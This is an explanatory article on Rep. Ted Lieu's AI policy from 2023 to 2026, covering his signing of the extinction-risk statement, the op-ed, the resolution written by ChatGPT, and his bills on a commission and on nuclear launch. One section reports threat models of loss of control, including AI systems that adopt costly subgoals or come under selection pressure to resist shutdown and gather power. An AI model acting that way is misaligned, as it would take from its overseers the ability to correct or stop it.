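# Ted Lieu on AI risk: the 2023 extinction statement, the New York Times op-ed and the ChatGPT resolution

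## Ted Lieu and the 2023 statement on extinction risk

Ted Lieu is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives whose district includes much of coastal Los Angeles County. In 2023 he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence appeal to treat human extinction from artificial intelligence as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote the statement and released it on 30 May. Most of the other signatories were researchers, academics and company executives. In January, Lieu had already asked Congress to regulate AI, both in a New York Times op-ed and in a House resolution written at his request by OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

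According to *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023), Lieu majored in computer science at Stanford, attended law school at Georgetown and then served on active duty in the Air Force's legal branch, the JAG Corps. He entered the House in 2015, after nine years in the California Legislature, and in 2023 he was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus.

Sources differ on how many members of Congress have that training. Selvin put Lieu among four members with a computer science "background". TIME counted three members out of 535 with a computer science degree, and Lieu gave the same figure in his January op-ed, in a passage on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2023). In November 2025, his office still called him one of three computer science majors in Congress, in *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (2025). Neither Selvin nor TIME names the other members, but "background" is a broader term than "degree",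 so one member with relevant work or coursework but no degree could explain the difference.

### The sentence and what it leaves out

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it places this risk beside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

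Lieu signed the statement, which holds that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the sort of attention it gives to pandemics and nuclear war. This is a weaker claim than it may sound, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign in good faith on the ground that the loss would be total. So can someone who puts it at one in two. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further by comparing the size of the two dangers rather than only the effort they deserve.

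The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how AI would kill everyone. DW pointed out on the day of release, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it also left open who should mitigate the risk. These omissions were deliberate. Kevin Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a text that could unite experts who disagreed about which risks were serious and what to do about them. Hendrycks told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had come up with the one-sentence format for much the same reason.

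The signers wanted quite different policies, so one can't infer from a signature what Lieu or anyone else favored. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, favored government licenses for makers of the largest models and an international agency like the one that polices nuclear energy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wanted to temporarily forbid AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world. That June, Lieu proposed a commission to study regulation.

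In a short preamble, the Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might help them do so. The Center also hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In game theory, a belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, everyone knows that the others hold it, and so on. Hendrycks thought the field lacked this knowledge of what others believed. He told Roose that many researchers worried in private, while even people inside the AI community assumed that only a handful of "doomers" were worried.

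Signing the statement also does not show how a person ranks extinction against the harms AI already causes. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that governments and industry were grappling with, and asked them to also confront the risk of extinction. A week later, the Center for AI Safety added arbitrary bias, cyberattacks and weaponization to the list in its newsletter. The Center argued that some remedies address several dangers at once. For example, making developers legally liable for what their systems do would cover both copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons.

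### Misuse and loss of control

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. People who take this risk seriously usually worry about two routes to extinction. One is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable AI system for mass killing. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, so a system with the wrong goal could keep pursuing it.

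Bengio had set out a fuller version shortly before the statement appeared, and DW summarized it. His starting point was that AI systems would before long take actions in the real world to reach their goals, as they already did inside closed games such as chess and Go. He then saw four ways for a very capable system to end up working against people:

- A malicious person tells it to do harm. Bengio considered this the main one.
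- Its designers specify the goal badly, and the system draws a mistaken conclusion about what they wanted.
- The goal itself is fine, but the system adopts subgoals that help it get there at too great a cost to people.
- Over a longer period, something like evolutionary pressure favors systems that behave selfishly and protect their own survival.

Only the case involving a malicious person is misuse. Nobody intends the harm in the other cases, which become catastrophic if people can also no longer intervene.

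The evolutionary case is the least intuitive, and the Center explained it in its newsletter. Natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and spread at rates that depend on those traits. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many variants, derive new ones from old ones and keep those that do best in the market. If variants that resist being switched off or that gather power do better, they will become more common, even though no engineer set out to build them. Companies could slow this down by holding back, but each has a reason to race while the others do, so the Center compared the situation to overfishing.

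These arguments were about future systems, and in 2023 they had gaps. Roose observed that researchers who warned of disruption on this scale sometimes did not explain how it would happen, and some skeptics thought the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat. The word "extinction" in the statement covers both routes, so it does not show which one Lieu or any other signer found more worrying.

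### When Lieu's name went on the list

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The list began with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on neural networks. LeCun had not signed. The chief executives of three leading AI companies were listed next: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Philosophers, physicists, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes appeared further down.

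The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in its press release that it had verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact. Later signers used a web form. In a 2024 version of the *Statement on AI Risk*, signers enter a work email address, title and affiliation in the form, and CAIS says it will send a verification email and add the name after a small delay.

Lieu now stands seventh on the Center for AI Safety's featured list of signers of the *Statement on AI Risk*, between the computer scientist Dawn Song and Bill Gates, but he was almost certainly not on the list from the start. The Center sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and lists Lieu as a notable figure. The Internet Archive captured the statement on 31 May 2023, the day after its release. A copy of that capture on another website has about 375 names, and neither Lieu nor any other member of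 Congress is among them. In that copy, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University comes directly after Song, where Lieu and Gates appear today.

A copy on a third party's website is not ideal evidence, but other documents from those days are consistent with it. The number of names is close to Roose's figure. The Center's press release named Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, as a notable signatory but did not mention Lieu, which would be odd if a serving US congressman had already signed. A passage on policymakers' reactions in the Center's newsletter a week later mentioned Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and the White House, but not Lieu.

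His name was public by 20 June, when a news article on his office's website, *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), described him as "apparently the only elected official" to have signed. The Center therefore added him in the three weeks after 31 May. Given the delay it warns of, he may have signed somewhat earlier.

The article's writer hedged the claim that he was the only one and did not explain how anyone had checked it. The article also misdates the statement to June and calls Ken Buck, a Republican sponsor of Lieu's commission bill, "Ted Buck". Still, the claim is consistent with the list. The other politicians on it on 31 May had either left elected office, like Kaljulaid, or held an unelected post, like Lord Browne of the British House of Lords. By 2024 the Center had added Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, and two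 more British peers, and Lieu was still the only member of Congress among the featured names. He is the only one known to have signed by June 2023, but it is unclear whether a colleague joined later, lower down the list.

It was unusual for an elected official to sign, partly because governments had barely begun to discuss the subject. According to the Center, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier. By early June, the Biden administration had a research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of tasks.

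Lieu's reasons for signing are unknown. No known interview, post or newsletter of his from May to July 2023 explains them. His remarks in the June article concern the commission bill. TIME and Selvin both spoke with him about AI later that year, but neither brought up the statement.

We can't safely assume that Lieu meant exactly what the statement says, because at least one other signer did not. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons had persuaded him. He thought spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar", and admitted afterward that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Schneier also quoted the AI writers Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off.

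### The pause letter of March 2023

The statement was the second open letter on AI in about two months, and people easily confuse the two. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Fox News' *CONGRESS WEIGHS IN* reported more than 1,400 signatories within days, and the total later passed 30,000.

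The May statement made no such demand. David Meyer noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) that it was short enough to quote in full. The absence of a demand affected who was willing to sign. Bengio signed both documents, but the March letter drew few names from the leading labs, which would have had to stop work. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign the May statement and carry on training their next models.

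There is no evidence that Lieu signed the March letter. Fox News did not include him among the signers it named or the members of Congress it asked for reactions, but it named only a few of the thousands of signers, so he could still be one of them. Of the members it asked, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, agreed with Musk that AI development should slow down, while Victoria Spartz of Indiana was more concerned about who owns people's data. Lieu certainly signed the May statement, but it did not commit him to a pause of any length.

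### Lieu's acts on AI in 2023

- 23 January: Lieu calls for AI regulation in the New York Times.
- 26 January: he introduces the resolution that ChatGPT wrote, H.Res. 66, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *REP LIEU INTRODUCES FIRST FEDERAL LEGISLATION EVER WRITTEN BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2023), presented as a first in the history of Congress.
- April: with co-sponsors from both parties, he introduces a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own.
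- Between 31 May and 20 June: CAIS adds his name to the Statement on AI Risk.
- 20 June: he introduces the National AI Commission Act with Buck and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *REPS LIEU, BUCK, ESHOO AND SEN SCHATZ INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN, BICAMERAL BILL* (2023).
- August: he tells TIME that regulating AI is one of his top priorities.

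## The case for regulation in January 2023: the op-ed and the ChatGPT resolution

Four months before the Statement on AI Risk came out, Lieu (2023) called for a federal agency to regulate AI and proposed that a commission first work out its design. In *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, his op-ed for the New York Times, he based the case for regulation on quite different dangers from the statement's and did not mention extinction or the loss of human control over AI systems.

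### The op-ed

ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph of Lieu's New York Times op-ed. Lieu had asked it for "an attention grabbing first paragraph" of an op-ed in favor of regulating AI. Within seconds it described a world with autonomous weapons in the streets, biased systems making decisions about people's lives, and hackers launching devastating cyberattacks. Lieu disclosed this in the next paragraph and wrote that the text reflected his views.

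The most frightening dangers in the op-ed appear in a paragraph written by a chatbot, which Lieu had told to grab attention. He endorsed the whole paragraph, but he never returned to autonomous weapons or cyberattacks in the part he wrote himself, so the paragraph is weak evidence of what worried him most at the time.

Lieu was "enthralled" by AI, which already helped to prevent credit card fraud, predict the weather and detect diseases early. He was also "freaked out" by AI that nobody checks or regulates. He called some of its harm "merely disruptive". Teachers and newspaper editors might struggle to tell whether a person had written a text, and deepfakes could pass for real photographs and videos.

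Lieu wrote that other harm "could be deadly". On Thanksgiving 2022, Tesla's "full self-driving" feature apparently malfunctioned in San Francisco's Yerba Buena Tunnel. The car stopped suddenly, and the resulting pileup injured nine people. He conceded that the exact cause was not yet clear. He also wrote that social media algorithms had helped radicalize foreign terrorists and domestic white supremacists.

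Finally, AI could cause widespread discrimination. Facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin, so police who use it may misidentify innocent people. Lieu also described how Madison Square Garden's owner had used the technology to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing the company. This is a different problem, because the system worked as its owner intended and better accuracy would only have made it more effective. Lieu's concern there was that governments and companies could use surveillance to learn exactly where people are and what they are doing.

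Lieu's argument for an agency drew on his experience as a legislator. He and his staff had worked with privacy and technology experts for more than two years on a bill about police use of facial recognition, which he introduced in 2022. He still had to build a coalition to pass it, and it covered just one application of AI. He concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a separate law for each use. He argued that an agency could move faster, employ experts and reverse its mistakes.

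Creating an agency also requires an act of Congress, which would be much harder to pass than a facial recognition bill. Lieu thought Congress would never go from almost no regulation to an agency in one step, so he promised a bill for a nonpartisan commission. The commission would recommend how to structure the agency, which types of AI to regulate and what standards to apply. He wrote that a smart toaster might not need regulation, but a self-driving car that can exceed 100 miles per hour does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had already drafted a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and Lieu wanted to build binding rules on top of it.

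### The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration

Lieu cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent. He argued that the way molecules interact with millions of different human bodies is also complicated and poorly understood, yet Congress created an agency to regulate drugs. He used the comparison only to answer the objection that AI is too complicated to regulate. He did not propose requiring government approval before AI systems are sold, as is required for new drugs.

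Senators and witnesses took the comparison further at a Senate hearing in May 2023, citing the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. The libertarian magazine called this a terrible idea that would slow innovation and hardly reduce the risks.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the longer case against an "FDA for algorithms" that year in an essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. They warned of "technological stagnation" if new AI applications needed approval before release, because developers update their systems weekly or even daily. They also had two objections to any new AI agency, with or without licensing:

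- Expertise: judging AI in transport takes different knowledge from judging it in policing or music, and dozens of existing agencies already have that knowledge. An agency for all uses of AI would oversee the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator".
- Regulatory capture: an agency can end up serving the companies it regulates. The leading AI companies would help to write the first rules and would gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs.

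The point about expertise applies directly to Lieu's op-ed, though the one about licensing does not. His own examples of a toaster and a car show that the risk of AI depends on how it is used. As Thierer and Chilson noted, the federal road safety agency can already recall unsafe products, so the tunnel crash is a poor argument for a new regulator. Facial recognition at an arena is a better one, because no agency specializes in entrances to sports venues. Thierer and Chilson would leave such cases to consumer protection agencies, which police unfair and deceptive practices, but openly barring a rival's lawyers is not obviously unfair or deceptive.

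One problem with the phrase "an FDA for AI" is that it can mean many things. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, called the comparison a "blunt instrument" and preferred to ask which of the FDA's functions, such as approval before sale, would suit AI.

Lieu has kept using the FDA comparison. In a TEDx talk in November 2025, according to his office's summary, he recalled that the modern FDA dates from the 1930s, after a medicine containing antifreeze had killed more than 100 people. He had cited the FDA in 2023 to show that Congress can regulate what it does not fully understand, but by 2025 he was using it to warn against waiting for deaths. The idea of an FDA for AI also surfaced in the Trump administration in 2026, when comments by White House adviser Kevin Hassett led the chief of staff to reassure the industry. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make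 America Less Safe* responded by quoting President Trump's complaint that FDA approval is "slow and burdensome".

### The resolution that ChatGPT wrote

Three days after the op-ed, Lieu introduced House Resolution 66. This time ChatGPT wrote the whole text. According to his office, Lieu told the chatbot that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for "a comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". The text he introduced matches the output his office printed, apart from some punctuation and an added "Now".

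The resolution runs to only 168 words by the count in Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not*. The official version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), has four "whereas" clauses. Two state that AI could greatly improve people's lives, and that it is advancing rapidly and could change how they live and work. The other two give Congress a responsibility to make AI safe, ethical and respectful of Americans' rights and privacy, to spread its benefits widely and to minimize its risks. A single resolving clause expresses the House's support for "Congress focusing on AI" for those same purposes. The resolution does not define AI or name any particular danger, and it leaves out the agency and the commission that Lieu had called for earlier that week.

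H.Res. 66 is a simple resolution, which states the view of one chamber of Congress and has no force of law. The House sent it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day Lieu introduced it, and nothing further happened. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), lists Lieu as the only sponsor.

In Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), Lieu said he wanted to push Congress to better understand AI and its good and bad uses. He said AI was still at the stage of a horse-drawn wagon but would become "a jet airplane with a personality in just a few years". He also offered his prompt as an example of how deceptive AI can be, since teachers could no longer easily tell whether a student had written an essay.

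The resolution worked as a demonstration of that kind because it was so bland. Roll Call found it indistinguishable from the ones congressional staff write. But resolutions of general support are among the most formulaic texts Congress produces, and imitating one is far easier than drafting a law with definitions, duties and penalties. David Broniatowski of George Washington University told Spectrum News that ChatGPT could state falsehoods because it had no way to tell what was true. Writing H.Res. 66 barely tested that weakness, because the resolution makes almost no factual claims. Broniatowski still welcomed the attention from Congress. He thought legislation like Lieu's might politicize AI but that new policy was necessary.

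Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, also used ChatGPT in Congress that week, giving a one-minute floor speech it had written about his plan for a joint AI research center with Israel. He later wrote on Twitter that he meant the speech as a call to action and hadn't given it just to be first.

The House had already addressed AI in December 2020, when it adopted H.Res. 1250, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2020), a far longer simple resolution on national AI strategy. It defined AI and set out five principles: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research, and ethics, which included reducing bias and protecting privacy. It specifically supported crisis communications with China and Russia to make AI systems less likely to cause unintended escalation. It also asked congressional committees to find out which existing laws apply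 to AI and where the gaps are.

H.Res. 66 therefore added no policy to what the House had already endorsed, and was new only in being written by ChatGPT. The 2020 resolution called for federal oversight of AI to start with a review of existing regulatory frameworks, whereas Lieu's op-ed started from the need for a new agency. Over the next two years, he and his colleagues moved toward the 2020 position.

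### The National AI Commission Act

In January, Lieu wanted the commission to recommend how to structure an agency. By June, when he introduced his commission bill, the agency was less certain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have the commission recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed". The commission would also study whether a body could feasibly oversee powerful general-purpose AI systems, and develop binding rules that vary with the risk of each application.

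The commission would have had 20 members, half from each party. The top Republican and the top Democrat in each chamber would have appointed three members each. The president would have appointed the other eight, but would have had to choose four from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in Congress.

The bill also sets deadlines:

- Within 45 days of enactment: the appointment of all members, with a first meeting by day 60.
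- Six months after the last appointment: an interim report, with proposals for any urgent regulation or enforcement.
- Six months later: a final report, with recommendations for a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework".
- One year after that: a follow-up report, after which the commission would close within 30 days.

Press accounts differ on the timing. Selvin wrote that the commission would have a year to produce its final report, which matches the bill. The New Republic's *There’s a Lot We Don’t Know* listed the recommendations as due "within two years", when the follow-up report would have been due.

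Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI, supported the bill but told Selvin that it came "so late in the game". Lieu replied that Congress could pass regulation in the meantime, and the bill includes a clause saying so. But Buck, the Republican co-lead, said in the announcement from Lieu's office that Congress should consider expert opinions before the government takes action. Jason Oxman, the head of a tech industry association, praised lawmakers for "fully understanding AI technology before considering how it might be regulated". A company that wanted no regulation could have supported the commission for the same reason.

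Roberts also feared that the panel would be "too beholden to industry". The bill offers some protection by sorting members by background into four groups (technical, civil society, industry and workforce, and government), none of which may hold a majority. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI critic, thought this mix would help avoid rules that favor incumbents. But the bill has no rule on conflicts of interest, so a computer scientist employed by an AI company could sit as a technical member.

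She also wanted more public accountability and fewer closed-door meetings, as did Lieu. In September, after the Senate had heard from tech leaders in private, he complained that the public had no idea what they had said, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He saw a commission as the transparent alternative, but his bill does not require it to meet in public or publish its reports, which would go to Congress and the president.

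The bill attracted ten cosponsors, five from each party, including the progressive Pramila Jayapal and moderate Republicans such as Brian Fitzpatrick. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) shows that the bill went to the same committee as H.Res. 66 and got no further. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The House task force

Congress studied AI anyway, using its own members instead of outside experts. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Lieu was co-chair. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. If Congress had enacted the commission bill on the day Lieu introduced it, the commission's final report would have been due about four months earlier.

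The task force went against the op-ed on the main question. Its principles included regulation by sector, in which the agency that already oversees cars or medicines also oversees the AI in them, and "an incremental approach", according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*. At the launch, Obernolte rejected new bureaucracies and universal licensing, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). His examples of agencies already regulating AI included the FDA, which he said had issued nearly 1,000 permits for AI in medical devices. Lieu had cited the FDA in 2023 when he argued for a new agency.

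The report runs to 273 pages and makes 85 or 89 recommendations, depending on who counted, but it endorses no bills. Axios (2024) reported that naming specific bills had proved counterproductive because members disagreed over the language. Obernolte was relaxed about this and said that "we've got some runway". But the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* that Congress had produced two AI reports, one in each chamber, and lacked the political will to act on either.

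The report was a consensus document among 24 members, so it does not prove that Lieu himself had given up on an agency. In his statement in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), published by Hakeem Jeffries's office, he called it "only the first step" and did not discuss the choice between one regulator and many. Other evidence suggests that he had come to support sector-specific regulation. In September 2023 he was already asking for more regulators with AI training in sectors such as aviation and cars. More recently, The American Bazaar described him as an advocate of the sector-specific approach, with agencies like the FDA writing rules for their own fields.

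In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals to carry out parts of the report, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). The bill's AI standards are voluntary, which Lieu had considered a flaw in NIST's framework in 2023.

A separate proposal, known as GAAIA, is closer to his original plan. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would move the Center for AI Standards and Innovation out of NIST and put it in charge of transparency and auditing rules for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

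### When to legislate

ChatGPT wrote the op-ed's sentence claiming that "the time to act is now". In his own paragraphs, Lieu asked Congress to proceed in steps. He was openly cautious in September 2023, when he said at a Washington Post event that there comes a point when it is too late to legislate, but "it can also be too early". He said he did not know how Congress would even define AI if it had to regulate it the following week. MeriTalk took this as a warning that it was too early for any AI legislation, which goes further than what he said. Shortly before, he had told TIME that Congress could already legislate on "certain discrete problems", and he had bills on nuclear launches and facial recognition.

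In 2023, Lieu wanted Congress to pass narrow laws at once and a general framework after some study. That position was coherent, but it depended on Congress passing the framework soon, which it had not done by July 2025. The Insights Association's *Setting Regulatory Guardrails for AI* (2025) covered a summit that month where Lieu explained the delay by saying it was "hard at the very beginning to understand" the technology.

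The delay had a drawback, which Lieu acknowledged. AI agents, which take actions such as booking flights or sending emails, spread within months of the task force's report. In *AI isn’t just standing by. It’s doing things — without guardrails*, Lieu (2025) explained that the task force had not discussed general-purpose agents because "they weren’t really a thing yet". He wanted companies that deploy large language models at scale to disclose their safety tests and the results. He also wanted the House to turn the task force into a select committee that could hold public hearings and put witnesses under oath. He wrote that the government was far behind but could still catch up if it acted now. That November, in the TEDx talk, he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible.

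In July 2026 Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI", which had advanced faster than he had thought possible. He said in The Hill's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026) that he could not name one law with guardrails on AI that House Republican leaders had passed that term. By November he was pressing for a vote on his "kill switch" bill before the term ended.

In 2023 Lieu had treated uncertainty about AI as a reason for Congress to wait a little. In 2026 he still thought that nobody could foresee what AI would look like in two or three years, but he now used this to argue against a draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Because AI was moving so quickly, he preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed.

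## How Lieu placed world-ending AI beside everyday harms

In the summer of 2023, soon after CAIS added his name to the statement, Lieu began explaining AI to audiences with a scheme that covered both world-ending AI and biased hiring software. He asked them to picture a large ocean and a small lake. The ocean holds all the AI that lawmakers don't care about, such as a smart toaster that favors bagels over rye toast. The lake holds the AI they might want to regulate, which Lieu sorted into three buckets.

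### The three buckets

The fullest record of the scheme is Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the transcript of a webinar on 14 September that Lieu joined from the House cloakroom. He described the buckets as follows:

- AI that can destroy the world. His main example was AI that launches a nuclear weapon by itself, and his remedy was a ban.
- AI that can kill individuals. A malfunctioning phone isn't moving at 50 miles per hour, he said, but a malfunctioning car may be. He wanted more regulators, at state and federal level, who understand AI in planes, trains and cars.
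- AI that harms society without killing anyone. He named biased algorithms in hiring and lending, and facial recognition. He had a bill on police use of facial recognition but no specific remedy for the others.

Lieu had already presented the scheme in a conversation with Buck on 22 June, two days after he introduced the commission bill. Georgetown Law's *A Conversation on AI Regulation* (2023) links to a recording. The main written account, *Rep. Lieu On AI* (2023) from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, summed up the societal bucket as "racist AI". Lieu's quoted words are milder. He said facial recognition was "amazing, but it is less accurate for people with darker skin". He described the buckets again to the Rotary Club of Beverly Hills on 14 August, according to the Beverly Hills Courier, and at the Washington Post Live event about a week after the Brookings webinar.

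The scheme barely changed over those three months. Lieu listed the buckets in the same order and each time called societal harm the hardest kind to deal with. MeriTalk reported that he added "unfair monetization" to the societal harms at the Post event. His only substantial addition was at Brookings, where he put engineered viruses in the world-ending bucket with nuclear weapons.

Lieu said little about why societal harm is the hardest, but the likely reason is that Congress can't easily ban the systems that cause it. It can ban AI from launching nuclear weapons because hardly anyone wants that and the US government controls all of the American ones. But thousands of employers and police departments buy hiring software and facial recognition, and many of them benefit from it, so lawmakers have to decide how much error to accept, who should measure it and what happens when a system fails.

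Vehicles fall in between, because the harm is obvious and agencies already exist to prevent it. Lieu asked for more AI expertise in those agencies, but this did not commit him to regulating AI by sector. At Brookings he said he was "agnostic" between creating a single AI agency and giving, for example, eight existing agencies more power over AI in their own fields.

### The nuclear launch bill

Lieu introduced his bill on world-ending AI on 26 April 2023, about five weeks before the Statement on AI Risk came out, so the statement can't have prompted it. U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, as the original co-sponsors. The U.S. Congress text of the Senate version, which Ed Markey introduced on 1 May, lists Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders as co-sponsors.

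The bill would bar the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that lacks "meaningful human control". It borrows the Pentagon's definition of such a system, which is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. Meaningful human control requires people to control two things:

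- the selection and engagement of targets
- the time, location and manner of use.

The bill was already close to US policy. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the bill quotes, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023) presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy". A president who rewrote the posture review would still be bound by the bill's spending ban unless Congress repealed it.

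The bill covered targeting and launch but, unlike the review, did not cover the information on which a president acts. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president ordered a strike in response, the launch would still pass the bill's test, because people would have chosen the targets and when to strike.

The bill never got out of committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Lieu also tried to attach the rule to the annual defense policy bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) would have required the Secretary of Defense to ensure meaningful human control over any nuclear launch, and it defined the term as his bill did. Lieu dropped the definition in a revision dated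 10 July, a change that would have left the Pentagon more room to decide what counted as meaningful.

*Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* (Kasperowicz, 2023) reported that two Republicans and four other Democrats backed the amendment. It was one of more than 1,300 that members had proposed. It does not appear among the nuclear provisions in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2023) of the act. The summary covers only selected provisions, but leaving this one out would be strange, so the amendment probably failed.

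Congress did pass a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in December 2024, as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked that principle to the position of both President Biden and China.

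On the law firm BakerHostetler's podcast *The Cloakroom with Peter Roskam* (2026), Lieu said he had passed a law last term under which "we're never going to let AI launch a nuclear weapon by itself". He most likely meant section 1638. His description of its purpose is fair, and the Center for AI Policy, in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, also took it to mean that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. But section 1638 doesn't ban spending or define human control, and its "should not" is much weaker than the language of Lieu's bill.

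It is also unclear how much Lieu contributed to the section. Encode, an advocacy group, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it had helped develop the section with the offices of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Lieu sat on neither committee, though his bill and amendment had put the idea before the House a year earlier.

In summer 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the next defense act.

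### The facial recognition bill

In the societal bucket, Lieu's counterpart to the nuclear bill was the Facial Recognition Act, which he introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it would regulate how police use the technology to identify, investigate and arrest people. Unlike the nuclear bill, which would ban a use of AI, it would allow one within limits. That helps explain why it took Lieu so long to write.

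Lieu argued mainly from equal protection, the constitutional rule that the law must treat people alike. If police used facial recognition nationwide, it would misidentify minorities at higher rates, which Lieu called "a huge equal protection violation". A court might disagree, since US courts generally require proof that the government meant to discriminate. If unequal error rates alone would not win a lawsuit, that is a reason for Congress to legislate.

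Better accuracy would weaken that argument but not the second one from Lieu's office, that police threaten civil liberties when they use such a powerful surveillance tool without transparency or reasonable limits.

### What "destroy the world" meant in 2023

At Brookings, the economist Anton Korinek, who had also signed the Statement on AI Risk, read it aloud and asked Lieu how he explained AI's risks and opportunities to his constituents. Lieu replied that the statement identified two risks, "Nuclear weapons and pandemics". He described how AI could make each worse.

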